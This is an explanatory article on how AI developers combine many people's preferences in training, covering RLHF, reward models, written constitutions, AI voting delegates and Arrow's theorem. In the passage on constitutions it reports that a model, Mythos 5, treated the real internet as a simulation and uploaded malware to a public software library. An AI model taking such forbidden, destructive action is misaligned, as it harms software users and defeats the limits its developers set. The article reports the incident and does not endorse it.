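# Combining people's preferences in AI decisions, and checking that each person's input was counted

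## From many people's preferences to one decision

Preference aggregation turns a group's often conflicting judgements into one decision, as an election does. Companies that build AI systems face a similar task, because they train and instruct one system using the judgements of many people, who disagree about how it should behave. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, supplies most of the concepts for analysing this problem. Cryptographers working on election security have also built ways for voters to check that their votes were counted.

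For example, a developer might ask 100 people which of three answers an AI assistant should give when a user asks whether a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whatever their means) would help the economy. Answer A takes a clear position. Answer B sets out the arguments on both sides. Answer C only reports what happened in pilot schemes. Each person ranks all three.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
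|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | B | C |
| 25 | A | C | B |
| 8 | B | A | C |
| 26 | B | C | A |
| 26 | C | B | A |

The numbers are invented, but the disagreement is realistic. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI dataset of criteria for judging chatbot answers, includes nearly the same question. One criterion that participants rated for it was to give arguments for and against, and another was to take a clear, one-sided stance.

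A table like this is a preference profile, the full list of what each person in a group prefers. An aggregation rule turns a preference profile into one decision, ranking or set of scores. The developer must use some rule, since the assistant will answer the question somehow, and the choice matters because well-known rules produce different winners from this table.

### One person's input, stage by stage

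Suppose Dana is one of the 25 people who rank A first, C second and B third. She wants the assistant to take a position. If it won't, she prefers the evidence alone to a two-sided summary.

Dana first has to state her preference, and she can only rank what the developer shows her. If her ideal answer takes a position and also cites the pilot schemes, no option on the list matches it. Real consultations have this limit too. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, participants ranked four ready-made responses to prompts the company had selected, and they had to be able to read English. Some people never get to state a preference. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, the organisers admitted only people who had recently talked and read about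 generative AI. This filter was reasonable, because pilot participants without that background were confused and wrote off-topic statements, but it left out people who may one day have to deal with such systems.

Next the developer records what Dana said. A ranking is ordinal information, which gives an order but no distances. Cardinal information also gives amounts. Suppose Dana would give A 9 points out of 10, C 8 and B 1, while another member of her group of 25 would give A 9, C 2 and B 1. Dana would barely mind getting C instead of A, but the other member would mind a great deal. The table shows the same ranking for both. Hitzig and colleagues collected both kinds of information. Their participants ranked four responses and then rated criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the participant cared.

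Training data usually contains less information than a full ranking. It consists of pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two options one person prefers. Dana's ranking breaks down into three comparisons: A over C, A over B, and C over B. All 100 people's rankings would yield 300, but in practice an annotator, a person who judges outputs for a developer, sees only a few of the possible pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if each person supplies a single comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same data as one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing views. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) notes that the response format, whether a five-point scale, a yes-or-no question or a pairwise comparison, also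 affects both the raters' behaviour and the resulting model.

Then a person or program has to infer people's preferences from the recorded choices. Those choices do not necessarily reveal preferences, because habit, fatigue, context and strategy also shape them. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls this the inversion problem and gives the example of doctors, whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. Fatigue may also affect Dana's twentieth comparison of the afternoon. Even when she is alert, her choice doesn't show whether she put B last because it was balanced or because it was long.

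OpenAI's researchers had to make such inferences when they tried to turn rankings and written explanations into changes to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. They tried two methods, one led by a human researcher and one run by a reasoning model. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to take account of indirect suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not taken the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows how closely the proposals matched what they meant.

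The next step is to combine the preferences, and much of this happens in steps that look like editing. Hitzig and colleagues published their criteria in a full version, with about 15 per prompt on average, and a core version, which keeps at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. For the basic-income question, the core version keeps the request for thorough pros and cons but drops the request for the one-sided stance that Dana wanted. The researchers say the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

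Anthropic's experiment involved similar choices. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The team then removed duplicates and merged similar ideas, so three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. The team debated whether to keep the duplicates, which might have preserved majority opinion better, and Anthropic reported that it was not sure it had made the right trade-off. It also kept only statements that passed a threshold of agreement within each of two opinion groups. This aggregation rule let either group block a statement, even one that most participants supported.

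### How training uses the comparisons

The main method for turning comparisons into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard sequence. People see pairs of outputs from a language model and say which they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, a function that scores each possible output, to these comparisons, and then trains the language model by trial and adjustment to produce outputs that score highly.

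Fitting the scores requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A leads by one point, and 88 per cent if A leads by two.

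The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimizing a sum of penalties, one for each comparison. Each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the choice the person made. If A's score is currently one point above B's, Dana's choice of A over B adds 0.31 to the sum, and somebody else's choice of B over A adds 1.31. Dana's three comparisons are three terms in a long sum, and nothing in the standard calculation groups them or links them to her.

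The reward model also has to score outputs that nobody compared. Halpern and colleagues list three extrapolations: from the responses people judged to new responses, from the prompts in the dataset to new prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population of users. The last depends on who the developer asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that fitting a reward model to the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors leads to a system that optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

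The final training step can also lose a minority's preferences, even when the reward model's scores are accurate. Developers normally balance the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern and colleagues point out that if this penalty is weak, a small gap in scores can change a large share of the output. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 over two answers that the original model gave equally often. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by about 0.4. In an idealised version of the training step, a fairly strong penalty reproduces the 60–40 split in the model's answers. A penalty one-tenth as strong makes the favoured answer about 58 times as common as the other, or roughly 98 per cent of the output. Users would then almost never see the answer that 40 per cent of the group preferred, even though the reward model reflected their comparisons.

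Standard RLHF assumes that annotators are interchangeable observers of one underlying truth, so it treats disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues question this assumption. It works well enough for questions on which most people agree, but it poorly describes the 100 people in the table, whose rankings differ because they want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied the preferences of 15,000 people, using representative samples from five countries, and found substantial variation.

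### Written principles as a second way in

Public input can also enter through a constitution, a written set of principles for a system's behaviour that some developers use in training. In the original form of the method, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a language model receives some of the principles and two candidate answers, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes training data for a reward model. A principle about balance could therefore replace thousands of human comparisons between balanced and one-sided answers. The aggregation problem then arises earlier, in deciding who writes the principles and how the writers settle their disagreements.

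At present, AI companies mostly decide how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the constitution's external reviewers, said in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) that Anthropic is open about the fact that the document does not come from the governed. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar role as a shared framework for training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which lists public feedback among the things that have changed it. But OpenAI makes the final decision, and after the 2025 survey its internal reviewers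 adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and set others aside.

A principle that gets into the document may still not affect training. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,000 Americans, the team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, using the same prompts for both. The team later said that using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. The two models were about equally helpful and harmless, and the one clear difference was that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, so similar behaviour is not surprising, and it remains unclear how much the public's distinctive principles affected the model.

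The last stage is the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that the model's outputs might not always adhere to the document's ideals. The Harvard Gazette gives an example from a report Anthropic released in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library, arguably breaching one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. If a model can break its developer's firmest rules, it can also fail to follow the preferences that Dana and the rest of the public supplied.

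### Three questions about one person's input

Dana might reasonably want to know whether her input mattered. That could mean whether the developer understood her, whether the aggregation rule gave her preference due weight, or whether her input entered the calculation at all. Due weight normally means the same weight as everyone else's, though Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer might deliberately give experienced evaluators more weight.

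Dana can't tell from the result alone whether her ranking was counted. Suppose the developer's rule selects B, her last choice. The developer may still have read her ranking correctly, included it in the count and weighed it equally with the other 99. If the rule instead selects A, her favourite, after a software fault dropped her ranking, she will be content with the result and have no reason to suspect the fault, because A could win on the other 99 rankings.

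An organiser can understand a contribution and still leave it out. The moderators of Anthropic's experiment removed a statement that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Its meaning was clear, but it never reached the constitution. A system can also count a preference that a person does not hold. If Dana is tired and clicks B when she means C, the system can record her click correctly and count it at full weight.

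A developer can understand each person and count everything they submit, but still give some people too much weight. Participants in OpenAI's survey each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. If a developer pooled comparisons from such a survey to fit one reward model and didn't correct for this difference, a person who reviewed 20 prompts would contribute four times as many comparisons as a person who reviewed 5.

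Dana needs different evidence for each question. To find out whether the developer understood her, she has to see what it inferred and say whether that is right. Her weight depends on the rule and on how much everyone else contributed, so she would need to know both. To check that her input was included, she needs a record she can compare with her own submission. Voters in some elections already have such a record.

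## Inferring one person's preferences and combining many people's

Learning what one person wants is usually treated as an estimation problem. The standard method assumes that Dana has a stable preference, that her choices are imperfect evidence of it, and that more choices give a better estimate. Say she favours A over C only mildly and picks A 73 per cent of the time, which is a one-point lead in the Bradley–Terry model. The margin of error on the 73 per cent is about 17 percentage points either way after 25 choices, about 9 after 100, and below 2 after 2,500.

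A developer won't ask Dana the same question 2,500 times, and would instead pool her choices on similar questions. This adds the assumption that she wants the same thing from an answer about rent control as from one about basic income. The assumption that her preferences are stable can also fail. If Dana reads about the pilot schemes halfway through and changes her mind, averaging her choices from before and after gives a precise estimate of a preference she never held.

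### Disagreement as error and as conflict

A developer who applies the same method to 100 people has to assume that they are all trying to report the same thing. This is sometimes true, such as when they are asked whether a particular pilot scheme raised employment, because that question has only one right answer.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, explains why asking more people helps in such cases. It assumes that an odd number of people choose between two answers, that each has the same probability of being right, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

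If three people are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 people the figure is 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent.

The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than one person when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 2 per cent of the time. If all 101 people rely on the same mistaken article, their errors aren't independent, so their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion.

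Of the 100 people ranking answers about basic income, by contrast, 60 prefer B to A and 40 prefer A to B. A survey of a million people from the same population could measure the 60 per cent to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but 40 per cent would still prefer A. A developer who treated the rankings as noisy measurements of one correct ranking would conclude that the 40 people who prefer A were mistaken.

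A developer can't tell which situation they face from the split alone, because single comparisons don't distinguish firm disagreement from indifference, as Halpern and colleagues warned. Asking everyone twice would help. Committed people would all repeat their answers, but if all 100 people had a 60 per cent chance of picking B each time, only about 52 would (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Repeating the question doesn't catch every error, though, because someone with a false belief about the pilot schemes may give the same answer every time.

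Real ratings seem to contain both error and conflict. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. When several people rated the same answer, their ratings differed 85.3 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the conflict, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. But men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and people aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6 per cent less helpful than younger people did. Random errors wouldn't line up with gender and age like this. People within each group also disagreed considerably, so demographic differences explain only part of the variation.

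How a developer handles disagreement among raters affects the model. When Ali and colleagues trained models on every individual rating, toxicity fell by roughly 53 per cent more than when they trained on majority votes. Keeping every rating also leaves more training examples, which may account for some of the difference.

### Adding up what people want

One way to settle a real conflict is to consider how much each person cares. Economists represent this with utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes a person wants more. They usually measure utilities with gambles. If Dana is indifferent between getting C for certain and a coin toss between A and B, then her utility for C is halfway between her utilities for A and B.

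A person's choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities, but they don't fix the zero point or the unit, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of Dana's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the choices they predict, so this is harmless when only one person is involved.

It matters once someone adds up two people's numbers. Eli is one of the 26 people who rank B first, C second and A third.

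| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9 | 1 |
| Eli | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** |
| Eli, with his numbers multiplied by 3 | 6 | 18 |
| **Total after rescaling Eli** | **15** | **19** |

A wins with the original numbers and B wins after the rescaling, even though both sets of numbers represent the same choices by Eli. Before adding utilities, a developer has to decide how large a gap in Eli's utilities equals a given gap in Dana's, and Eli's and Dana's separate choices don't determine that.

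A common fix is to give everyone the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 10 for their best. If A and B are the only options, Dana's and Eli's scores then cancel out exactly, as would those of any two people who disagreed, even if one felt passionately and the other barely cared. This may be a fair way to give people an equal say, but choosing it is an ethical decision, and the scores don't measure how strongly each person feels. Rating forms have a similar problem, since a 10 on the CoVal scale doesn't necessarily mean the same thing to every participant.

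Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator doesn't solve the problem either, because the size of the scores then depends on how consistently the person chooses. Someone who cares just as much as Dana but pays less attention gets a smaller gap between scores. If a developer added up everyone's scores, careful annotators would count for more than careless ones.

### Harsanyi's theorem

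In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to support adding utilities anyway. It has three premises. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which require, among other things, that preferences be complete and consistent. The preferences of society, or of whoever chooses on its behalf, satisfy the same axioms. And whenever every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

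W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

The proof starts from the third premise, which means that society's utility for a gamble can depend only on individuals' expected utilities from it. For both individuals and society, expected utility averages over outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, preserves this averaging. If society must also prefer a gamble whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, the weights can all be positive.

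The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Multiplying Eli's utilities by 3 and dividing his weight by 3 leaves society's ranking unchanged. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is therefore meaningless until their utilities are on a common scale.

Some economists also reject the premise that society should satisfy the axioms. Peter Diamond gave the best-known argument in 1967. For example, two patients may have equal claims to a single dose of medicine. If their utilities and weights are equal, a weighted sum rates giving the dose to the first patient the same as tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

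Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. They argued that utilities inferred from gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose two people are cautious about risk, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If both have a well-being of 9, their utilities are 3 and 3. If one has 16 and the other has 4, their utilities are 4 and 2. The utilities add up to 6 in both cases, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks the two outcomes equally. A utilitarian would prefer the unequal outcome, because its total well-being is 20 rather than 18.

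Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the risks people will take for something are the best available measure of how much it matters to them. But this is a substantive claim about well-being that the theorem doesn't prove. So a developer who maximises a weighted sum of people's scores can't cite Harsanyi as proof that the result maximises their welfare.

### What annotators' judgements are for

Whether a developer should combine annotators' judgements at all depends on why it asked for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, as a jury's verdict does. Each role implies a different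 way of choosing annotators and combining their judgements.

| What annotators do | Whom to ask | How to combine their judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the developer | People likely to judge as the developer would | Usually a single yes-or-no label, with dissent treated as noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | A single label may be enough, for the reasons behind the jury theorem |
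| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the percentages, since the spread of opinion is the fact in question |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | Needs a further argument about fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

A developer would therefore treat the 60–40 split between B and A differently depending on the role it had given the 100 people. If they were standing in for the developer, it could overrule all of them. If they were giving evidence about public opinion, it should record that 60 per cent prefer B and then decide what to do. If they had authority, the split might settle the matter, provided majority rule was a fair way to decide. Coyne favours giving people authority over political controversies, on which reasonable people persistently disagree, and leaves matters of style mainly to the developer.

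Published training methods have used all three roles. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. It screened prospective annotators partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. In another 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Jury learning lets the developer choose which groups of annotators determine a decision, and in what proportions.

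Mixing incompatible annotator roles causes problems. Removing annotators who disagree with the company makes sense if they are standing in for it, but makes the sample unrepresentative if they are meant to reflect public opinion. Vague instructions also mix the roles, because some annotators will apply what they take to be company policy while others apply their own standards. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to defer to annotators while keeping control, which would make it look less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is.

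According to Coyne, annotators under the authority model probably need a company's consent to have authority over it, and the company can refuse. OpenAI kept the final decision after its 2025 survey, so participants provided evidence about public preferences but didn't decide anything. Coyne's main recommendation is to use separate procedures for separate qualities, such as accuracy and tone, but Coyne acknowledges that somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

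### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the whole approach, arguing that preferences are a poor substitute for values. Dana may rank A above B because she thinks an assistant owes its users an honest conclusion, while someone else with the same ranking may just like short answers. The ranking doesn't record the reason, which a developer would need to handle a new case well.

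They also deny that a rational person must be able to rank everything. Someone might find a frank answer and a tactful one so different that neither is better, without thinking them equally good. A form that forces a choice will record a preference anyway. People also often work out what they prefer while answering, so the question can partly create the preference it is supposed to measure.

They propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. For an assistant that answers questions about public policy, the developer would then ask what people with different values could accept from it. The most popular answer might not meet that standard.

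One reply is that people disagree about standards too, so agreeing on standards doesn't avoid the problem of aggregation. Anthropic's constitution experiment collected votes on general rules, and the organisers still had to set a threshold of agreement. A negotiation also needs rules about who takes part and what happens if the talks fail, and those rules help to determine the outcome. This reply seems right, but it doesn't address the complaint that rankings leave out people's reasons. A developer can take that complaint seriously by treating preferences as evidence of what people value.

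### AI delegates that predict a person's vote

Other proposals would let an AI system infer preferences that a person has never stated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a digital proxy that would learn someone's political views and vote on their behalf on every issue. This could be attractive because most people have time to choose between a few parties, each offering a bundle of policies, but not to study hundreds of separate proposals.

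Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested a version of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs of proposals from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models, fine-tuned on some of these choices, then predicted others. They did better than a rule that assumed people always choose the proposals of the candidate who shares their political orientation, but this is a fairly weak test for a system that votes on a person's behalf. The chapter builds on a 2024 paper and uses models from that period, such as GPT-3.5, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

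Researchers often report higher accuracy for "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person using a long record of their answers, but these figures need careful interpretation. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that one prominent study divides the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency in answering the same questions two weeks later. That study's agents scored 0.86 on a US social survey when given both an interview and survey answers, and 0.74 when given only demographic facts. If a person repeats 80 per cent of their own answers, a score of 0.86 means that the model gets about 69 per cent right.

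*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. The basic twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, or about 88 per cent of the human benchmark. Dividing by the benchmark is reasonable for judging a model, since nobody can predict someone's random slips. Raw accuracy matters more for a delegate, because the delegate has to cast the vote that the person would cast that day.

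A model can also have a low average error and still fail to represent individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires and found that many models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population or of the model. GPT-4 did better, though only for some traits. In the basic-income example, a delegate that always chose B over A would be right about 60 of the 100 people, but it would turn a 60–40 split into a unanimous vote.

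Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for this kind of distortion in real votes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B profiles of Americans who had reported voting Democratic or Republican in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Each profile listed the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and the models had to predict the person's vote. For the 5,141 voters in 2020, Claude was right 84.8 per cent of the time and Llama 85.8 per cent. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by only 3.1 points, and Llama's by 1.4.

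The errors were much larger for some groups. Both models put the Democratic share among Native American voters about 14 points too high, although that group had only 89 people. The samples of men and women were far larger. In 2020 Claude's predicted Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, and across the three elections it made the gender gap about three times its real size. These conditions were also fairly favourable for a delegate, because both models came out after all three elections and their training data may include a good deal about how each group voted.

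Taking a majority vote over repeated runs didn't correct Claude's mistakes, because when Qi and colleagues ran each profile five times, Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99 per cent of voters. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its error for Native American voters in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Removing gender from the profiles reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42 per cent, but removing race moved its estimate for Black voters from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low.

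The earlier *Generative AI voting* (2024) was more optimistic. It found that votes cast by AI matched people's collective results better than they matched individual votes, especially under equal shares and Phragmén's rule. These two methods of choosing public projects give groups of voters influence in proportion to their size. The two findings are compatible because random mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in a total, while mistakes that favour one side add up.

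Consider a referendum with 10,000 voters, of whom 5,100 (51 per cent) are in favour. Their delegates misread 12 per cent of supporters and 8 per cent of opponents:

- 612 supporters are recorded as opponents, which leaves 4,488 correct votes in favour.
- 392 opponents are recorded as supporters.
- The total in favour is 4,488 + 392 = 4,880, or 48.8 per cent.

The proposal fails although a majority supports it and the delegates read about 90 per cent of people correctly. If they had misread 10 per cent of each side, their overall accuracy would have been the same, but the result would have been 50.8 per cent in favour. So whether delegates are safe to use in a close vote depends on which people they misread as well as how many.

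Accuracy is even harder to judge when people would discuss an issue before voting. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents for each model it tested, using survey records from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

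Another question is whether a delegate should follow a person's views or serve the person's long-term interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares models given each instruction, and includes a case in which changing the instruction reverses the vote. Voting advice raises the same issue. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash received the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German voters and recommended a party to each. For a slim majority, it recommended a party closer to their stated views than the one they had supported. That could be useful as advice, but a delegate that cast those votes would have overruled more than half of the people it represented. The recommendations also matched those of an expert model for just under 70 per cent of voters, and appeared to favour the right-wing AfD over some smaller parties.

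A person's own view can easily be lost when an AI agent writes for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a working public platform where AI agents interview their users, write opinions for them and rank possible group statements. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the model's own habits supplied what the agents didn't know about their users' views.

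Users of the platform can edit or withdraw anything their agent has produced, and a weekly email shows them one action to review. A language model compares each action with the agent's stored notes and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. If the notes are wrong, the comparison may not reveal the mistake.

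## Voting rules and what social choice theory proves about them

The developer now has 100 rankings of the three answers about basic income and needs a rule for combining them. Answer A takes a position, B sets out both sides, and C only reports on the pilot schemes. Fifteen people rank them ABC, 25 (including Dana) ACB, 8 BAC, 26 (including Eli) BCA, and 26 CBA. Four well-known rules produce three different winners from these rankings.

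### Four rules and three winners

Plurality rule counts only first choices. A has 15 + 25 = 40 of them, B has 8 + 26 = 34 and C has 26. A therefore wins, even though 52 of the 100 people put A last.

Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot. C has the fewest, 26, so it is removed. All 26 of its supporters rank B second, so B's total rises from 34 to 60 and B beats A, which has 40.

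The other two rules use the results of every head-to-head contest.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| B against A | 60–40 |
| C against A | 52–48 |
| C against B | 51–49 |

The Borda count gives an option one point each time somebody prefers it to another option. With three options, that means two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. An option's total is therefore the sum of its votes in the head-to-head contests:

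- A: 40 + 48 = 88
- B: 60 + 49 = 109
- C: 52 + 51 = 103

B wins. Under pairwise majority, only the winner of each contest matters, and C wins because it beats both of the others. C is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each alternative.

Borda and pairwise majority disagree because only Borda takes the size of each win into account. B beats A by 20 votes and loses to C by only 2, which puts B first under Borda. C wins under pairwise majority because it beats both A and B, though narrowly. Instant runoff never compares B with C head to head, because C has already been eliminated. A developer who wants an answer with many enthusiastic supporters has some reason to use plurality, and one who wants to avoid overruling a majority has reason to use pairwise majority. Dana gets her favourite under plurality, her second choice under pairwise majority and her last choice under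 the other two.

### Majority rule with two options

These disagreements disappear when there are only two options. The economist Eric Maskin (2025) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that plurality, instant runoff and Borda all reduce to majority rule in that case.

There is also a good argument for majority rule when there are two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes. It must treat voters alike, so that the result stays the same if two people exchange ballots (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that the result reverses if everybody reverses their vote (neutrality). If a voter switches to an option, the switch must never hurt that option and must break a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness).

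The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the vote totals matter. If the vote is 50–50 and everyone reverses their vote, the totals stay the same, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality requires the result to reverse as well, so it must be a tie, the only result that stays the same when reversed. Positive responsiveness then means that one voter switching sides breaks the tie and that further switches in the same direction can't undo this.

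The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies other rules by the condition they break. A developer who gives experienced evaluators more weight breaks anonymity. A rule that keeps things as they are unless two-thirds support a change breaks neutrality. So does the threshold in Anthropic's constitution experiment, because a statement stayed out unless it had enough support in both opinion groups. Breaking neutrality can be reasonable, as when a jury presumes a defendant innocent.

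### Condorcet cycles

Applying majority rule to each pair is the obvious way to extend it to three options. This worked for the 100 people, but it can fail with only three:

- Person 1 ranks A, B, C.
- Person 2 ranks B, C, A.
- Person 3 ranks C, A, B.

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three people prefer the same other answer. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

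Suppose the developer runs a knockout tournament. If A and B meet first, A wins, then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins, then loses to A. If A and C meet first, C wins, then loses to B. The answer that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the winner.

The Borda count doesn't pick a winner here, since each answer gets three points. Any rule that treats all people equally and all answers equally must produce a three-way tie, because the three answers have the same pattern of support.

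### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't specific to majority rule. He considered every possible procedure for turning people's rankings into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on such a procedure:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people submit.
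- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.

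Each condition looks modest. Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no procedure satisfies all five.

One proof works by finding smaller and smaller groups that control the result. A group is decisive over a pair of options if society prefers the first option to the second whenever every member of the group does. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive over every pair.

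A group that can get its way on one pair of options, even when everyone outside it disagrees, can get its way on every pair. Suppose the group can do this for A over B. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, and let all the outsiders put B first, with A and C in either order. Society ranks A above B because the group gets its way, and B above C because everyone agrees on that, so it must rank A above C. By independence, this last ranking depends only on how people rank A against C, and the outsiders could have ranked those two either way. So the group is decisive over A and C. Repeating the argument extends its power to every pair.

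Now split a decisive group into two parts and give people the rankings from the Condorcet cycle:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

Both parts prefer B to C, so society does too. If society also prefers B to A, the second part has prevailed against everyone else. If not, society ranks A at least as high as B, and B above C, so it prefers A to C, and the first part has prevailed against everyone else. Either way, one of the two parts is decisive on its own, because a group that can decide one pair against everyone else can decide every pair.

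The same argument applies to that smaller group, and to any decisive group within it. Because the population is finite, repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

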